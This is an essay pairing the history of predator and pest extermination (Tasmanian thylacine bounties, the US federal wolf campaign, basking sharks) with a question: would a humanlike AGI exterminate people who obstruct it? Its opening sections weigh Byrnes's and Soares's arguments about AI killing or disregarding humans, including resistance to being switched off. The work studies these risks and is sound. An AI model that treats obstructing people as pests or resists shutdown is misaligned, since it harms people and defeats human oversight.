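# The extermination of predators and pests, and whether a humanlike AGI would treat people in its way as pests

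## Killing animals because they are in the way, and what it might show about AGI

The thylacine was a striped, dog-sized marsupial predator in Tasmania, where sheep farmers blamed it for attacks on their flocks. In 1888 the Tasmanian government began paying one pound for each adult scalp and ten shillings for each juvenile. Some farmers offered similar rewards, and the killing that followed did much to make the species extinct. The government wanted fewer thylacines and had no use for their meat or fur.

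People have treated many other animals this way, including wolves, tigers, and various birds and rodents that eat crops. The subject belongs mainly to the history of farming and to conservation biology, but it also bears on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that could learn and do almost anything a capable person can. One proposal for making AGI safe is to give it something like human social instincts, the innate drives behind compassion, spite, the desire for approval and similar reactions to others. But people with those instincts wiped out animals that got in their way, and an AGI with the same instincts might do that to people in its way.

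### Use, side effect and obstruction

People usually kill animals because they want something from them. Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, examined conservation records for 46,755 vertebrate species and found that people take 14,663 of them from the wild. A little over half of those species are used for food. Others are used as pets, medicines or trophies, and about a quarter have more than one use. According to the same records, use threatens 39 percent of the species taken.

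Other animals die because people want the place where they live. A farmer who drains a marsh to plant wheat may kill the frogs in it without disliking them or even noticing them. In 2016 HuffPost reported on an analysis in the journal *Nature* of 8,688 threatened or near-threatened species. Agriculture affected 62 percent of them, and over-exploitation, which includes hunting, fishing and logging, affected 72 percent. The figures overlap because a species can face both. They also combine species that people use with species harmed as a side effect, as when a logger takes a tree and destroys the owl's nest in it.

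People also kill animals that interfere with human activities. A wolf kills sheep, a sparrow eats grain, or a hawk takes the partridges that a landowner meant to shoot. According to *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Predation on Animal Prey Abundance*, predator control is among the oldest and most widespread forms of wildlife management, and its most common purposes worldwide are to protect livestock and to leave more game for hunters.

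A pest is an animal that people class by the nuisance it causes, whatever its species, so a rabbit is a pest when it eats a farmer's wheat but not when it is kept as a pet. Lethal control means killing animals to reduce damage, and it need not aim to remove the whole population. Extermination does have that aim, and it includes killing animals that have done no damage. If it succeeds in one region while the species survives elsewhere, the result is a local extinction. Governments have often paid for the killing through bounties, a sum for each animal killed, which hunters usually claim by handing in a scalp or another body part.

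Conservation biologists make much the same distinctions. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the best-known list of threatened species, has a standard catalogue of threats to them, reprinted in the Government of British Columbia's *Guidance for Threat Assessments* (2023). Under the hunting of land animals, the catalogue has separate entries for intentional use, unintentional effects, "persecution/control", and killings whose motive is unknown or unrecorded. Lost habitat comes under other headings, such as farming and housing. The catalogue lists kinds of human action but not how much damage each one does, as IUCN and CMP's *Classification of Direct Threats to the Conservation of Ecosystems & Species* makes explicit. Because persecution comes under the same broad heading as hunting and fishing, totals for that heading cannot show how much of the loss comes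 from killing animals because they are in the way.

Killing animals because they are in the way differs from harvesting them in how much the last few animals are worth to the killer. Someone who owns a herd of deer and sells the venison would lose all that income by killing the whole herd, and so has a selfish reason to keep a breeding stock. IUCN used this as a policy argument in 2025, when it announced guidelines on the harvest of threatened species and called sustainable use an "invaluable incentive for conservation". But the reason applies only to an owner, or to a group that can keep outsiders away. Where anybody may hunt, whoever spares an animal leaves it for the next hunter, so even a useful species can vanish. Darimont and colleagues cite evidence that Indigenous communities fished Pacific herring sustainably for millennia, until industrial fishing made the population collapse.

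A sheep farmer has no such reason to spare wolves, whether or not the farmer owns them. Even the last pair can breed, so the farmer loses the fewest sheep when there are no wolves at all. The only self-interested reason to stop killing them is the expense of hunting, which rises as wolves become harder to find. If killing the last wolves would cost more than the sheep they and their offspring would ever take, a farmer who counts only money will stop short of extermination. If poison makes the killing cheap, or a government pays for it, it may never become too expensive to continue.

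Animals do not always stay in one category. A bounty turns a nuisance into income for the hunter, and honeybees sting people but also pollinate their crops. Conservationists increasingly kill predators to protect rarer prey, so the project the predator obstructs is itself an attempt to save animals. Still, pure obstruction is the case that matters for AGI, because the concern is what happens to a creature that is worth nothing to a stronger one and gets in its way.

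### The inference from pests to people

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought a broad version of the comparison to many readers in his book *Homo Deus*, where he asks whether it would be acceptable for an artificial intelligence to exploit people and even kill them for its own needs. A 2016 review in *spiked* objected that Harari projects such a future without explaining how it would come about. The reviewer attributed Harari's certainty to his veganism, which is irrelevant to how machines would behave. But the complaint about the missing explanation is fair, because the way people have treated animals is not by itself a reason to expect a machine to treat people the same way.

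A humanlike AGI would supply the missing reason. Such an AGI is hypothetical; it would learn roughly as the brain does and have innate drives copied from human ones. Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who has spent years studying how human social instincts work and whether something like them could make an AGI safe. In *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, he says that computers running brain-like algorithms would be less like today's AI and "more like inviting a new intelligent species onto our planet". *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) starts from the hope that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently humanlike AGI probably can too. Byrnes would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights, and he warns that even the good drives may lead to different behaviour in a machine that did not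 grow up in a human body and a human culture.

The extermination of predators is awkward for this hope, because ordinary people carried it out with the ordinary set of instincts, compassion included. Set out in steps, the worry runs:

1. Humans have social instincts.
2. Humans exterminated animals that obstructed them.
3. A humanlike AGI would share those instincts.
4. People might obstruct what the AGI is trying to do.
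5. So the AGI might exterminate people.

In this weak form, the argument is persuasive. Steps 1 and 2 show that a creature can have human social instincts and still exterminate what is in its way, so nobody can infer safety from the instincts alone. Step 3 is true by definition, though nobody yet knows how to build such a system, and Byrnes himself calls the problem of writing good social motivations into code unsolved. Step 4 is easy to accept because people own the land and run the power stations, and they may want to switch the machine off. But the five steps do not contain the evidence needed to move from "might" to "probably would".

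Step 2 is about animals, but the conclusion is about people. An AGI could see people as a farmer sees wolves, or as a farmer sees neighbours, whom the farmer does not poison even if their sheepdogs are a nuisance. Byrnes thinks that the human brain has built-in detectors for other humans, which respond to faces, gaits, speech and touch. On his account, people reliably feel compassion for family members and reliably feel none for bacteria, but they differ about much of what lies between; some care about the feelings of flies. An AGI would need its own detectors, and whether humans would trigger them depends on how its designers built it and what it learned afterwards. If humans did not trigger them, the AGI might class people as pests. Even if they did, it might still kill people who were in its way, as humans have done to one another.

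The gap in power between an AGI and people may also differ from the gap between a farmer and a wolf. The farmer had a gun, poison and a state that paid bounties, and the wolf could neither resist for long nor promise to leave the sheep alone. People can make promises, and they can also build a rival machine, which makes them both more dangerous than wolves and more worth bargaining with. A wider gap makes it easier to kill the weaker party, but also easier to leave it alone. A farmer who could put up a perfect fence for free would have little reason to hunt. The effect of a wide gap on motives is less clear. Byrnes writes that he went back and forth for a long time on whether decent behaviour depends on some chance of getting caught, and so would collapse in an AGI that nobody could catch.

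Human instincts alone cannot explain why people exterminated animals that were in their way. Those instincts have hardly changed since 1888, yet several governments that once paid bounties for wolves now protect them. The killing may also have depended on circumstances such as thin profits, cheap poison, public money and the lack of any other way to guard a flock. This offers only limited reassurance about a humanlike AGI, because its circumstances could resemble those of a farmer at the time of the bounties more than those of a farmer today.

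A short exchange on an online forum shows how easily the argument moves from one kind of killing to another. One writer argued that people treat the powerless badly when resources are short, and that resources would always be short for an AGI because, while a person can eat only so much, an AGI could run more copies of itself on whatever computing power it obtained. If it behaved like humans, the writer said, it would destroy the human habitat just as humans destroy the habitats of other species. A second writer agreed that people are causing a mass extinction, but replied that it has not been fast, that people often exterminated species through ignorance rather than on purpose, and that they have regretted it and are trying to reverse the damage. This writer also mentioned animal rights movements, and creatures that people house and feed to mutual benefit, from cats to gut bacteria.

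Both writers were talking about lost habitat, which is a side effect. The reply has some force there, though people have kept clearing forests long after learning what it does to the animals. It does not carry over to animals killed because they are in the way. Tasmania paid a bounty for dead thylacines, so the killing was deliberate. Ignorance is not much of an excuse here either, since a farmer who learns more about wolves still loses sheep to them. The examples of cats and gut bacteria don't support the reply, because people keep them for what they provide. The point about regret does apply, but only if enough animals are left when people change their minds. There were still wolves to protect, but any regret about the thylacine came too late. An AGI that acted much faster than a government with a bounty scheme might leave itself no time to reconsider.

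### Indifferent and hostile harm

Indifferent harm is done to get something out of the way, with no weight given to the victim's interests and no wish for the victim to suffer. A householder who poisons mice wants a clean larder and does not think about how the mice die. In hostile harm, the attacker sees the victim as an enemy and welcomes the victim's suffering or thinks it deserved. Byrnes compares an AGI's disregard for human welfare with most people's "callous indifference" to the welfare of bacteria. He traces the wish to see enemies suffer to a separate drive, the reverse of the one that makes people want their friends to be happy.

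Killing out of indifference and killing out of hatred stop under different conditions. A householder who kills mice would be satisfied if they left on their own, but a person who hates an enemy may pursue him after he has given up and gone away. The remedies differ too. A designer who managed to leave spite out of an AGI would prevent much of the hostile harm but none of the indifferent harm, which requires only that the AGI's compassion not extend to the victim.

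Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI truly indifferent to humanity, and to sentient life in general, would destroy all the sentient life that began on Earth. He rejects the hope that it might let people live because it had no particular reason to go out of its way to kill them. The AI in his argument has no fellow feeling at all. A humanlike AGI would have some, but the history of pests casts doubt on whether it would extend that feeling to people who got in its way, since most people stop feeling it for mice that get into their food.

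The evidence comes from several fields. Histories of the campaigns against wolves, other predators and crop pests record who did the killing, who paid for it and what reasons they gave, though the stated reasons may not be the real ones. The history of settlers and states killing people who stood in their way helps show whether being human protects a victim. Studies of farm losses with and without lethal control test whether the killing worked, and so whether necessity can explain it. Laws that later protected the same predators show how much behavior can change without a change in instincts. Psychologists have run experiments on when people will harm animals and one another, with more control over the conditions than historians have, but with much less at stake than on a farm or a frontier. Nobody has a humanlike AGI to observe, so applying this evidence to AGI depends on theories about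 how social drives work in the brain and what a much stronger agent would gain by removing people.

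## How wolves were wiped out

The people who killed off the wolves of the United States left unusually full records, because many worked for the government or wanted money from it. Gray wolves once lived across most of the country. By about 1950, only a small population remained in the lower 48 states, in northeastern Minnesota and Michigan, according to PBS's *Wolf Wars*, a short history of the campaign.

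The conflict began with livestock. The early English colonists knew that wolves kept away from people; Thomas Morton wrote in 1637 that a wolf would run from a man like a frightened dog. But the colonists let their cattle, sheep and pigs graze at the edges of the settlements with little protection, and wolves killed them easily.

Bounties followed, but they worked slowly. Virginia rewarded people for killing wolves almost from its founding, at times with as much as $25 a scalp, but had wolves until about 1850. Vernon Bailey, a naturalist at the federal Bureau of Biological Survey, took this history from an 1896 article by T. S. Palmer for *Wolves in Relation to Stock, Game, and the National Forest Reserves* (1907), which he wrote as a manual for killing wolves.

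Palmer also looked at Europe, where the English began trying to get rid of their wolves under King Edgar in the tenth century and did not succeed until the start of the sixteenth. If the online reference site Surf Wiki is right, Edward I, who died in 1307, ordered the killing of every wolf in his kingdom about two centuries before this was achieved. France had paid bounties for more than a hundred years when it raised them in 1882, and it still paid for nearly 8,000 wolves over twelve years.

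### Wolves as fur and wolves as pests

In 1843 American settlers in Oregon's Willamette Valley formed the Oregon Wolf Association and set bounties on predators. A coyote's scalp earned 50 cents, a lynx's $1.50, a bear's $2, a wolf's $3 and a mountain lion's $5, according to Binus (2005), writing for the Oregon Historical Society. Indians who handed in scalps got half as much as whites. As in Tasmania, the bounties were meant to reduce the number of predators.

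On the Great Plains, people killed wolves partly to sell their fur. The National Wildlife Federation quotes an account of two hunters in the mid-1800s who made more than $4,000 in one winter. Freelance "wolfers" also worked in Yellowstone National Park, where they laced the carcasses of elk and other hoofed animals with strychnine. *The Wolves of Yellowstone* (Weaver, 1978) reports that they were there by 1877. In 1880, the park's superintendent reported that wolves and coyotes had been nearly exterminated because their hides were valuable and they were easy to poison.

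These men killed wolves because the wolves were useful to them, so their kills are weak evidence about how people treat animals that are merely in the way. Killing wolves for profit and killing them to protect livestock also overlapped. Bailey noted in 1907 that a good winter skin sold for $4 to $6, and he hoped this would tempt trappers and "enterprising ranch boys" to help protect the herds.

Meanwhile people had changed what wolves ate. Wolves on the plains had lived on buffalo until hunters destroyed the herds and ranchers brought in even larger numbers of cattle. Bailey thought wolves had kept up their numbers on the cattle ranges, and in some places increased, despite constant hunting. At Big Piney, Wyoming, he examined wolf droppings in about fifty places and found mainly cattle or horse hair in nine-tenths of them. Antelope were wintering a few miles away, but he found almost no sign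 that the wolves ate them.

The droppings are better evidence than most of what ranchers told Bailey, because they show what the wolves ate regardless of whether anyone had a reason to exaggerate. They can't show how many cattle the wolves killed or how many they found already dead, so Bailey estimated the number killed. He watched the movements of four wolves in New Mexico, talked to ranchers nearby and guessed that each wolf killed one animal every three days, or about a hundred a year. At $10 a head, which he considered very low, each wolf cost the ranchers $1,000 a year.

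### What happened in 1885, 1905 and 1915

Histories of the federal campaign give three different starting dates. The earliest is 1885, when Congress first funded a Section of Economic Ornithology in the Department of Agriculture (National Wildlife Research Center, *Bureau of Biological Survey Field Reports and Maps*). This office, which grew into the Biological Survey, began with research and had not yet been told to kill wolves. *The Conflicted Mission of the United States Bureau of Biological Survey* (Mastroni, 2012) describes how its early staff mapped where animals lived and worked out which ones helped or harmed farmers.

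In 1905 the Forest Service began hiring trappers to kill wolves in the national forests. Stockmen had been complaining that federal land was a breeding ground for wolves, and in 1906 the Forest Service asked the Survey for help. The Survey sent Bailey to Wyoming and New Mexico. When he got back, President Theodore Roosevelt invited him to the White House, but nobody recorded their conversation.

Bailey's report partly defended the Forest Service against the stockmen. He mapped twenty dens in western Wyoming and concluded that wolves there bred mostly in the foothills below the forests, then followed the cattle up the mountains in June. He admitted that wolves did breed in some of the forests farther south. The chief of the Forest Service published the report, and his agency had an interest in the Wyoming finding, but readers could check the map.

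In 1915, the Survey got its own money for killing predators. In *Destruction of Predatory Animals for Suppression of Rabies*, McAdoo (1916) forwarded to the Senate a letter from the Secretary of Agriculture, D. F. Houston, explaining the arrangement. For the fiscal year that began in July 1915, Congress had told the department to spend at least $125,000 on destroying wolves and other predators in national forests and on public land. The Survey split the West into districts and gave each one an inspector with a force of hunters and trappers.

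Houston wrote to ask for another $75,000 because rabies had broken out among coyotes and other wild animals in the Northwest. He mentioned only farming and rabies, though Binus connects the 1915 decision with the need for meat in the First World War, which the United States did not enter until 1917.

### Bait, traps and dens

Strychnine let a few people kill animals over a very large area. But it is extremely bitter, and many ranchers spread the powder on a carcass, where a wolf would taste it and walk away. Bailey told them to seal the poison in gelatin capsules, hide the capsules in lumps of beef fat and drop these along a scented trail. Poisoned wolves often ran a long way before they died, so hunters lost many of the skins and nobody could count the dead accurately.

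Federal hunters later used poison on a scale that no ranch could match. Two of them, mainly after coyotes, laid a 300-mile line of poison in about five weeks, using 20 horses and burros as bait, according to a press release kept by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1922), the Survey's successor. Redington and Young (1931), in *Information for the Guidance of Field Men and Cooperators*, told the Survey's hunters to use poison only where traps would not do, but added that any other method would cost too much on the great stock ranges.

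Trapping took more skill. Bailey told trappers to bury a steel trap beside a path that wolves used, fasten it to a stone of 30 or 40 pounds, and wear old gloves to hide their own smell. He recommended using the scent of beef that had rotted in a bottle for weeks to lure the wolves. Most of the wolves trappers caught were less than a year old. Bailey thought a wolf that survived its first few years had an excellent chance of dying of old age, and he failed to catch or poison any of the adults around the dens he studied.

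Bailey considered killing the pups in their dens the surest and cheapest method. A litter usually had eight to eleven pups, born in March or early April, when there was often enough snow left for a rider to follow the parents' tracks. A man could usually crawl into the den and pull the pups out, using a hook on a stick if they hid in a crevice. The pups had not yet killed any calves, but Bailey expected them to start in the fall.

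Bailey also recommended wolf-proof fences for small pastures and winter feeding grounds, where he thought a fence would often cost less than the stock that wolves killed in a season. Ranchers could hardly fence the open range, so fences were not much of an alternative there.

### Bounties against salaries

In the twelve years up to 1906, Wyoming paid state bounties on about 20,800 wolves. Bailey saw little sign that this had reduced the number of wolves, and he blamed the way bounties worked.

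In Wyoming's upper Green River Valley, a hunter could collect bounties on the same wolf from the stockmen's association, the county and the state. Together they paid $16 for a pup, $26 for a grown male and $46 for a pregnant female. A litter of eight pups was worth $128. A hunter could collect the mother's bounty only once, but if he spared her and took the pups, he might collect another $128 the next spring. Bailey heard men boast that they knew where dens were and had left the pups to grow up for the higher bounty. Another hunter might find the den first, which may be why it was profitable to keep its location secret.

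People also passed off coyotes as wolves to collect bounties. Professional hunters went wherever the pay was highest, and once they had cleared one range, wolves moved in from the next. One Montana sheep herder told Bailey that wolves howled around his camp every night and killed some of the sheep, but that he didn't kill the wolves because there was no bounty at the time.

The alternative to bounties was to pay hunters a salary. A. F. Averill, the Survey's chief inspector for Oregon and Washington, argued for this in the *Oregonian* newspaper in April 1917. According to Binus's summary, he called bounties an inefficient way to exterminate predators and wanted salaried hunters under federal oversight. Averill was in charge of such hunters, so he was hardly neutral. But his argument makes sense, because a salaried hunter loses no future income by killing a mother wolf with her pups, and his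 employer can send him after wolves that are too hard to catch to be worth a bounty hunter's time.

In practice, the federal system was closer to the bounty system than this suggests. W. B. Bell, who ran the federal hunters from Washington, told the Sunday Oregonian (1921) that the Survey judged its men by the skins and scalps they delivered and soon dropped those who delivered none. Some of the federal hunters were former bounty hunters. Wyoming Tales and Trails, a local history site, describes a man called Rattlesnake Jack, who killed 98 wolves in one year for a single ranch. In 1902 a livestock association was offering him $96 for a grown wolf and $23 for a young one. By 1911 he was working for the federal government.

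The kill totals don't clearly support the officials either. The U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Government Hunters Kill Many Predatory Animals* (1921) reported that federal hunters and their state partners had killed 3,630 wolves since 1915. Wyoming alone had paid bounties on more than five times as many in twice the time. In the Black Hills of South Dakota, hunters claimed bounties on 55 wolves in 1911 but only eight in 1915, which suggests that most of the wolves there were dead before the federal hunters started.

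Bounties, fur hunting and ranchers' poison probably killed most of the wolves, and salaried hunters were probably better at killing the few that were left. This is uncertain because some of Wyoming's "wolves" were surely coyotes, and the number of claims can fall because people hunt less. Palmer wrote in 1896 that bounties had not exterminated a single species in any state, but they could still have been responsible for most of the killing.

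### Who counted the dead

The department based its figure of 3,630 wolves on scalps. It left out animals killed by poison, which it thought might double the total. Wolves were a small share of the 156,150 predators in the same count, 133,604 of which were coyotes.

Later totals are harder to interpret. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1945) reported that the program had destroyed 1,771,663 predators between July 1915 and June 1944, almost nine-tenths of them coyotes, but gave no total for wolves. It listed 1,170 wolves for the last of those years, about twice as many as in 1921, although gray wolves had nearly disappeared from the West by then. Many of the 1,170 may have been the smaller red wolves of Texas and its neighbors. Some may have been coyotes, since Bailey had warned that wolves and coyotes were very hard to tell apart in certain places.

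In 1921 the department also assumed a value for the livestock destroyed by each animal it killed: $1,000 for a wolf or mountain lion, $500 for a stock-killing bear and $50 for a coyote or bobcat. The department did not explain where the $1,000 figure for wolves came from, but Bailey had worked out the same figure for four wolves in New Mexico in 1907.

Bell said that the hunters had saved stockmen about $6 million in the fiscal year 1920, at a cost of $500,000. At the department's own value for each animal, the scalps taken over six years represent about $12 million in savings, or $2 million a year. Doubling this to allow for poisoned animals gives $4 million. Bell may have been describing an unusually good year, or he may have included losses that the dead animals would have caused in later years. Either way, he multiplied a kill count by a guess and did not compare ranchers' losses before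 and after the hunters came. Later researchers did try to measure those losses.

### The Custer Wolf

The Custer Wolf, a pale gray male that appeared around Custer, South Dakota, in 1911, became famous as the government's hunters closed in on the last wolves. Ranchers blamed him for killing $25,000 worth of livestock over nine years. The bounty on him rose from $100 to $500, about ten times the usual price for a wolf. Sherman (1921), a newspaper writer working from the Department of Agriculture's newsletter, described bounty hunters who wanted the money and sportsmen who wanted the reputation. Poison, traps and a large party of riders who surrounded him all failed. Some ranchers gave up and said they would have to board the wolf for the rest of his life, according to *How The Custer Wolf Got The Best Of A Famed Outlaw Hunter* (Dorothy, 2025).

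In March 1920 the Survey sent a hunter, H. P. Williams, with orders to stay until the wolf was dead. Williams put a scent on his shoes that made the wolf think a female was nearby. The wolf followed him around the whole line of traps, then went off and dug a new den. Two coyotes that lived on the wolf's leftovers warned him by running away whenever Williams came close, so Williams shot them. Several traps caught the wolf briefly, but he escaped. On October 11 a trap held on to his foot. He broke its swivel and ran with the trap still attached, and Williams followed him for three miles and shot him. The wolf weighed 98 pounds, less than the average male.

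The hunt could still have been about money. Bell's budget of $500,000 for 300 to 400 hunters works out to between $1,250 and $1,700 per man a year, so seven months of Williams's time probably cost around $700 to $1,000. The wolf's supposed damage averaged almost $2,800 a year. If that figure is roughly right, the hunt would have paid for itself within months, even though the wolf was old and hunters had killed his mate in 1916.

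But the $25,000 came from the stockmen's own estimates, and nobody could have known that one wolf did all the damage. Bounty hunters killed dozens of other wolves in the Black Hills in the year he appeared. A government poster quoted by PBS gives the same $25,000 total, but over seven years instead of nine. The reward the ranchers offered for him, which was never more than $500, may be a better guide to their losses than their estimates. It is still imperfect, because each rancher would have preferred that his neighbors pay it.

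The ranchers who talked of boarding the wolf had apparently decided that catching it was no longer worth the trouble. Then the government sent a man to catch it, at little or no extra cost to them. That subsidy probably mattered more in this case than it had when wolves were common.

### Money, fear, hatred and the bureau's own interest

Money is the best-supported motive in the records. Ranchers spent their own money on killing wolves, which people seldom do over invented losses. The president of one New Mexico cattle company told Bailey that he had paid $50 each for ten wolves and thought that cheap. Redington and Young wrote that states and other partners had contributed far more than the federal government since 1915, though some of that money came from taxpayers who owned no cattle.

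There is less sign that people feared wolves. The colonists knew that wolves avoided them, and Bailey wrote about the danger to livestock, not to people. He thought the worst risk in crawling into a den was an infected scratch from a pup. Rabies did endanger people, and Bell recalled that it was why the force of hunters grew so large. But before Houston asked for emergency money to fight the disease, Congress had already voted the first $125,000 to protect farming and livestock.

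It is harder to judge how much hatred drove the killing. PBS retells a story about the painter John James Audubon, who in 1814 watched a farmer in the Ohio Valley mutilate wolves caught in his pits and set dogs on them. The wolves had killed nearly all of the farmer's sheep, and he said he was paying them off in full. This was hostile harm, because he could have protected his sheep by killing the wolves quickly.

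A century later, people described wolves in language just as angry. Dixon Merritt, who wrote the press release on the Custer Wolf, called him "the master criminal of the animal world", and Bell spoke of the wolf's cruelty and the "fiendishness" of his instincts. But Merritt was a humorist by trade, and both men were selling the bureau's work to the public. Williams's own account of the hunt is mostly about tracks and traps, and he admitted he had feared the gun would not fire. Dorothy says he deeply respected the animal.

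Bailey's manual has almost none of this anger. He calls wolves pests, describes how to poison them and then explains how to dry the skins. Some of the people involved probably did exterminate wolves without hating them, as the manual suggests, but few people would write in an official manual that they enjoyed the work. The letters in Bailey's report aren't representative of ranchers in general either, because people who had lost a few calves and thought little of it had no reason to write to Washington.

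The Survey had interests of its own. Stockmen helped it get money from Congress, and Mastroni argues that it could not count on lasting support from anyone, because it had to protect some animals while killing others. Its officials described their aims differently as circumstances changed. In 1920 the annual report for the New Mexico district, which the National Wildlife Federation quotes, called for an organized effort "until the last animal is taken". When a reporter asked Bell in 1921 whether the government planned to exterminate predators, he doubted that it could, "at least for a long time". In 1931, after several years of protest from scientists and with wolves gone from most of the West, Redington and Young wrote that the policy had always been control rather than complete eradication.

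Ranchers' losses explain the killing of wolves least well in Yellowstone, where the park's managers were not protecting livestock. According to Weaver, people killed at least 136 wolves inside the park between 1914 and 1926, about 80 of them pups. He took most of his numbers from the superintendents' monthly reports; their annual reports add up to only 114. In 1915 the superintendent called wolves a menace to the elk, deer, mountain sheep and antelope, and according to another report in 1922, the killing had to go on whether or not "certain game conservationists" approved.

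The National Park Service's *Preserving Nature in the National Parks* reports that Horace Albright, who became the agency's director in 1929, defined predators as species that ate the animals visitors enjoyed seeing. Rangers had a small stake in the killing because they could often sell some of the pelts for themselves. The parks had a larger stake because the elk that wolves ate helped attract tourists, but no rancher's living depended on those elk.

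## Other predators and crop pests, and why some survived

Governments have tried to get rid of many animals besides the wolf. Some are now extinct, and others are more widespread than when the killing began.

| Animal and place | What it obstructed | How people killed it, and who paid | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thylacine, Tasmania | Sheep farming and fur trapping | Snares; bounties from landowners, then the government | 1830–1909 | Extinct |
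| Caspian tiger, Central Asia and the Caucasus | New farms | Army hunts; Russian government | Early 1900s | Probably extinct |
| South China tiger, China | Officially a pest | Uncontrolled hunting, with government approval | 1950s–1970s | About 4,000 in 1950, 150–200 by 1982, now almost gone from the wild |
| Basking shark, British Columbia | Salmon nets | A blade on a patrol boat, and ramming; federal government | 1955–1969 | Almost gone from the province's waters |
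| Brown rat, Campbell Island, New Zealand | Protection of native wildlife | Eradication program; national government | By 2004 | Gone from the island |
| Brown rat, Alberta | Farming | Control program; provincial government | Since the early 1950s | Kept out, apart from strays |
| Coyote, United States | Sheep farming | Poison, traps and guns; federal, state and stockmen's money | Since the 1840s | Spread across most of the continent |
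| Common wombat, Victoria | Farming | Bounty | Until 1966 | Not threatened |
| Seals and sea lions, British Columbia | Salmon fishing | Shooting and bounties; federal government | 1949 to at least 1963 | Still there |
| Bald eagle, Alaska | Probably fishing | Bounty | Now ended | Still there |

### The thylacine

When European settlers reached Tasmania in 1803, thylacines were thinly spread over most of the island. By 1830 farm owners were pooling money to pay for thylacine skins, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Extinction of the thylacine*. The Van Diemen's Land Company employed a "tigerman" at Woolnorth, a large estate where it kept sheep and cattle. Haygarth (2021) describes the tigerman as an ordinary stockman who mended fences and mustered cattle for a low wage, and hunted wallabies and possums for extra income. His only additional duty was to keep a line of snares across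 a neck of land where the company thought thylacines entered the estate.

In the 1880s the price of wool fell and many sheep farms failed. The Buckland and Spring Bay Tiger and Eagle Extermination Society petitioned the government, saying that its members couldn't farm because of thylacines. Kathryn Medlock, a museum curator quoted by the tourism site Discover Tasmania, says that some people opposed the bounty and that parliament passed it by one vote.

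The farmers had little evidence against the thylacine. Robert Paddle, a psychologist who studies the animal's history, could find only six published accounts of thylacines killing sheep, the last from 1871. Thylacines probably killed sheep more often than that, because a shepherd who lost a lamb had little reason to publish the fact. The sheep industry's official reports are harder to dismiss, and they did not list the thylacine as even a minor threat. The National Museum blames feral dogs and bad management for most of the losses, and an article in Times Higher Education adds that the sheep companies had chosen unsuitable land. Thylacines did interfere with fur trappers, by eating the wallabies and possums caught in their snares.

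So people killed the animals partly for losses the animals hadn't caused. A farmer acts on what he believes an animal costs him, and the animal can't correct him. An AGI might likewise blame people for losses they didn't cause. But it might also track its losses more accurately than the Tasmanian farmers did, and people could argue with it.

Paddle (2012), in *The thylacine's last straw*, used government ledgers and police station records to count 2,209 bounties between May 1888 and June 1909, 159 of them for young animals. Payments peaked at 168 in 1901. There were still 116 in 1905, but only 46 the next year and two in the first half of 1909. The total of 2,209 is large for a species that may have numbered only 2,000 to 4,000 before the settlers came. It also leaves out every animal that nobody claimed for, and the true total for those years may be up to twice as high.

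The sudden drop after 1905 led some researchers to suspect an epidemic. Paddle found letters in which zoo and museum staff described thylacines with mange, sores and bare patches, and he calculated that the disease more than halved how long captive animals lived. At the Woolnorth estate, people killed or caught 66 thylacines in the ten years from 1874 and only 29 in the next ten, as one would expect if the population was shrinking. In the following decade the number rose to 55, including 28 in 1900 and 1901. The estate still had one part-time tigerman and his bounty had not changed, so Paddle infers that sick animals were easier to catch.

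Prowse, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *No need for disease*, tested whether settlers could have caused the thylacine's extinction without an epidemic. They first simulated the thylacine alone, using official bounty numbers and habitat loss. It died out in about a quarter of the runs that started with 2,000 animals, in very few that started with 2,500, and in none that started with more. Adding a moderate epidemic between 1906 and 1909 made little difference. Then they added the kangaroos and wallabies that thylacines ate, and the sheep that competed with them for grass. In these runs, the thylacine population fell by an average of 52 percent before the government paid its first bounty, and even without disease the species could die out from any starting number tested.

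The simulations show that the thylacine could have died out without disease, but they don't rule disease out. They also use fertility rates from the Tasmanian devil, a smaller relative, because nobody had measured the thylacine's. Paddle's letters are good evidence that captive animals were ill. But he says the disease also struck devils, which were not covered by the thylacine bounty and are still alive. Most likely, sheep reduced the thylacine's food supply, hunters then killed adults faster than the rest could replace them, and disease sped up the extinction.

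Scientists and other Tasmanians knew the thylacine was becoming rare while the bounty was still running, according to the University of Tasmania's *Natural Phenomenon*. A 1928 law nevertheless listed it as wholly unprotected. The government gave it full protection on July 10, 1936, and the last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo 59 days later.

### Basking sharks and salmon nets

The basking shark, the second-largest fish in the world, eats plankton, but it fed in the same waters as salmon and got tangled in the salmon nets. Wallace and Gisborne (2006) report in *How BC Killed All the Sharks* that in British Columbia, on Canada's Pacific coast, a shark typically ruined a quarter to a half of a net worth $350 to $400, while its oily liver sold for about $36 to $48. Fishermen might have thought of the shark as a catch if its liver had been worth more than the net.

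In the late 1940s fishermen asked every year for a bounty on basking sharks. The provincial fisheries department refused, calling the sharks a natural hazard, "just like a storm or any other act of nature". In 1949, however, the federal fisheries department put them on its list of "Destructive Pests", along with black bears, seals, sea lions, kingfishers and merganser ducks. In June 1953 sharks wrecked the nets of at least 30 fishermen. Insurance covered the loss, but the fishermen were losing patience.

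Two years later the department had a steel blade fitted to the bow of a patrol boat, the *Comox Post*. The crew lowered its edge just under the water and drove it through sharks feeding at the surface. According to the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound, the aim was to kill all of them. The crew killed 65 sharks in 1955, 105 in 1956 and 413 in all, including 34 on a single day.

The department's annual reports for Barkley Sound, where the boat worked, suggest that the killing protected nets for a while. COSEWIC, the committee that assesses endangered wildlife in Canada, has transcribed the reports. Fishermen reported very little net damage after the 105 kills of 1956. In 1967, the crew killed 21 sharks in two days and the complaints stopped. But the department was reporting on its own work, and sharks came and went with the seasons, so some may have been about to leave.

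Fishing nets probably killed more sharks than the blade. COSEWIC estimates that between 1945 and 1970, 400 to 1,500 sharks died in nets, other patrol boats rammed 200 to 300, and people killed 50 to 400 for sport. On those figures, government boats caused roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the deaths. The estimate leaves out sharks killed for their livers.

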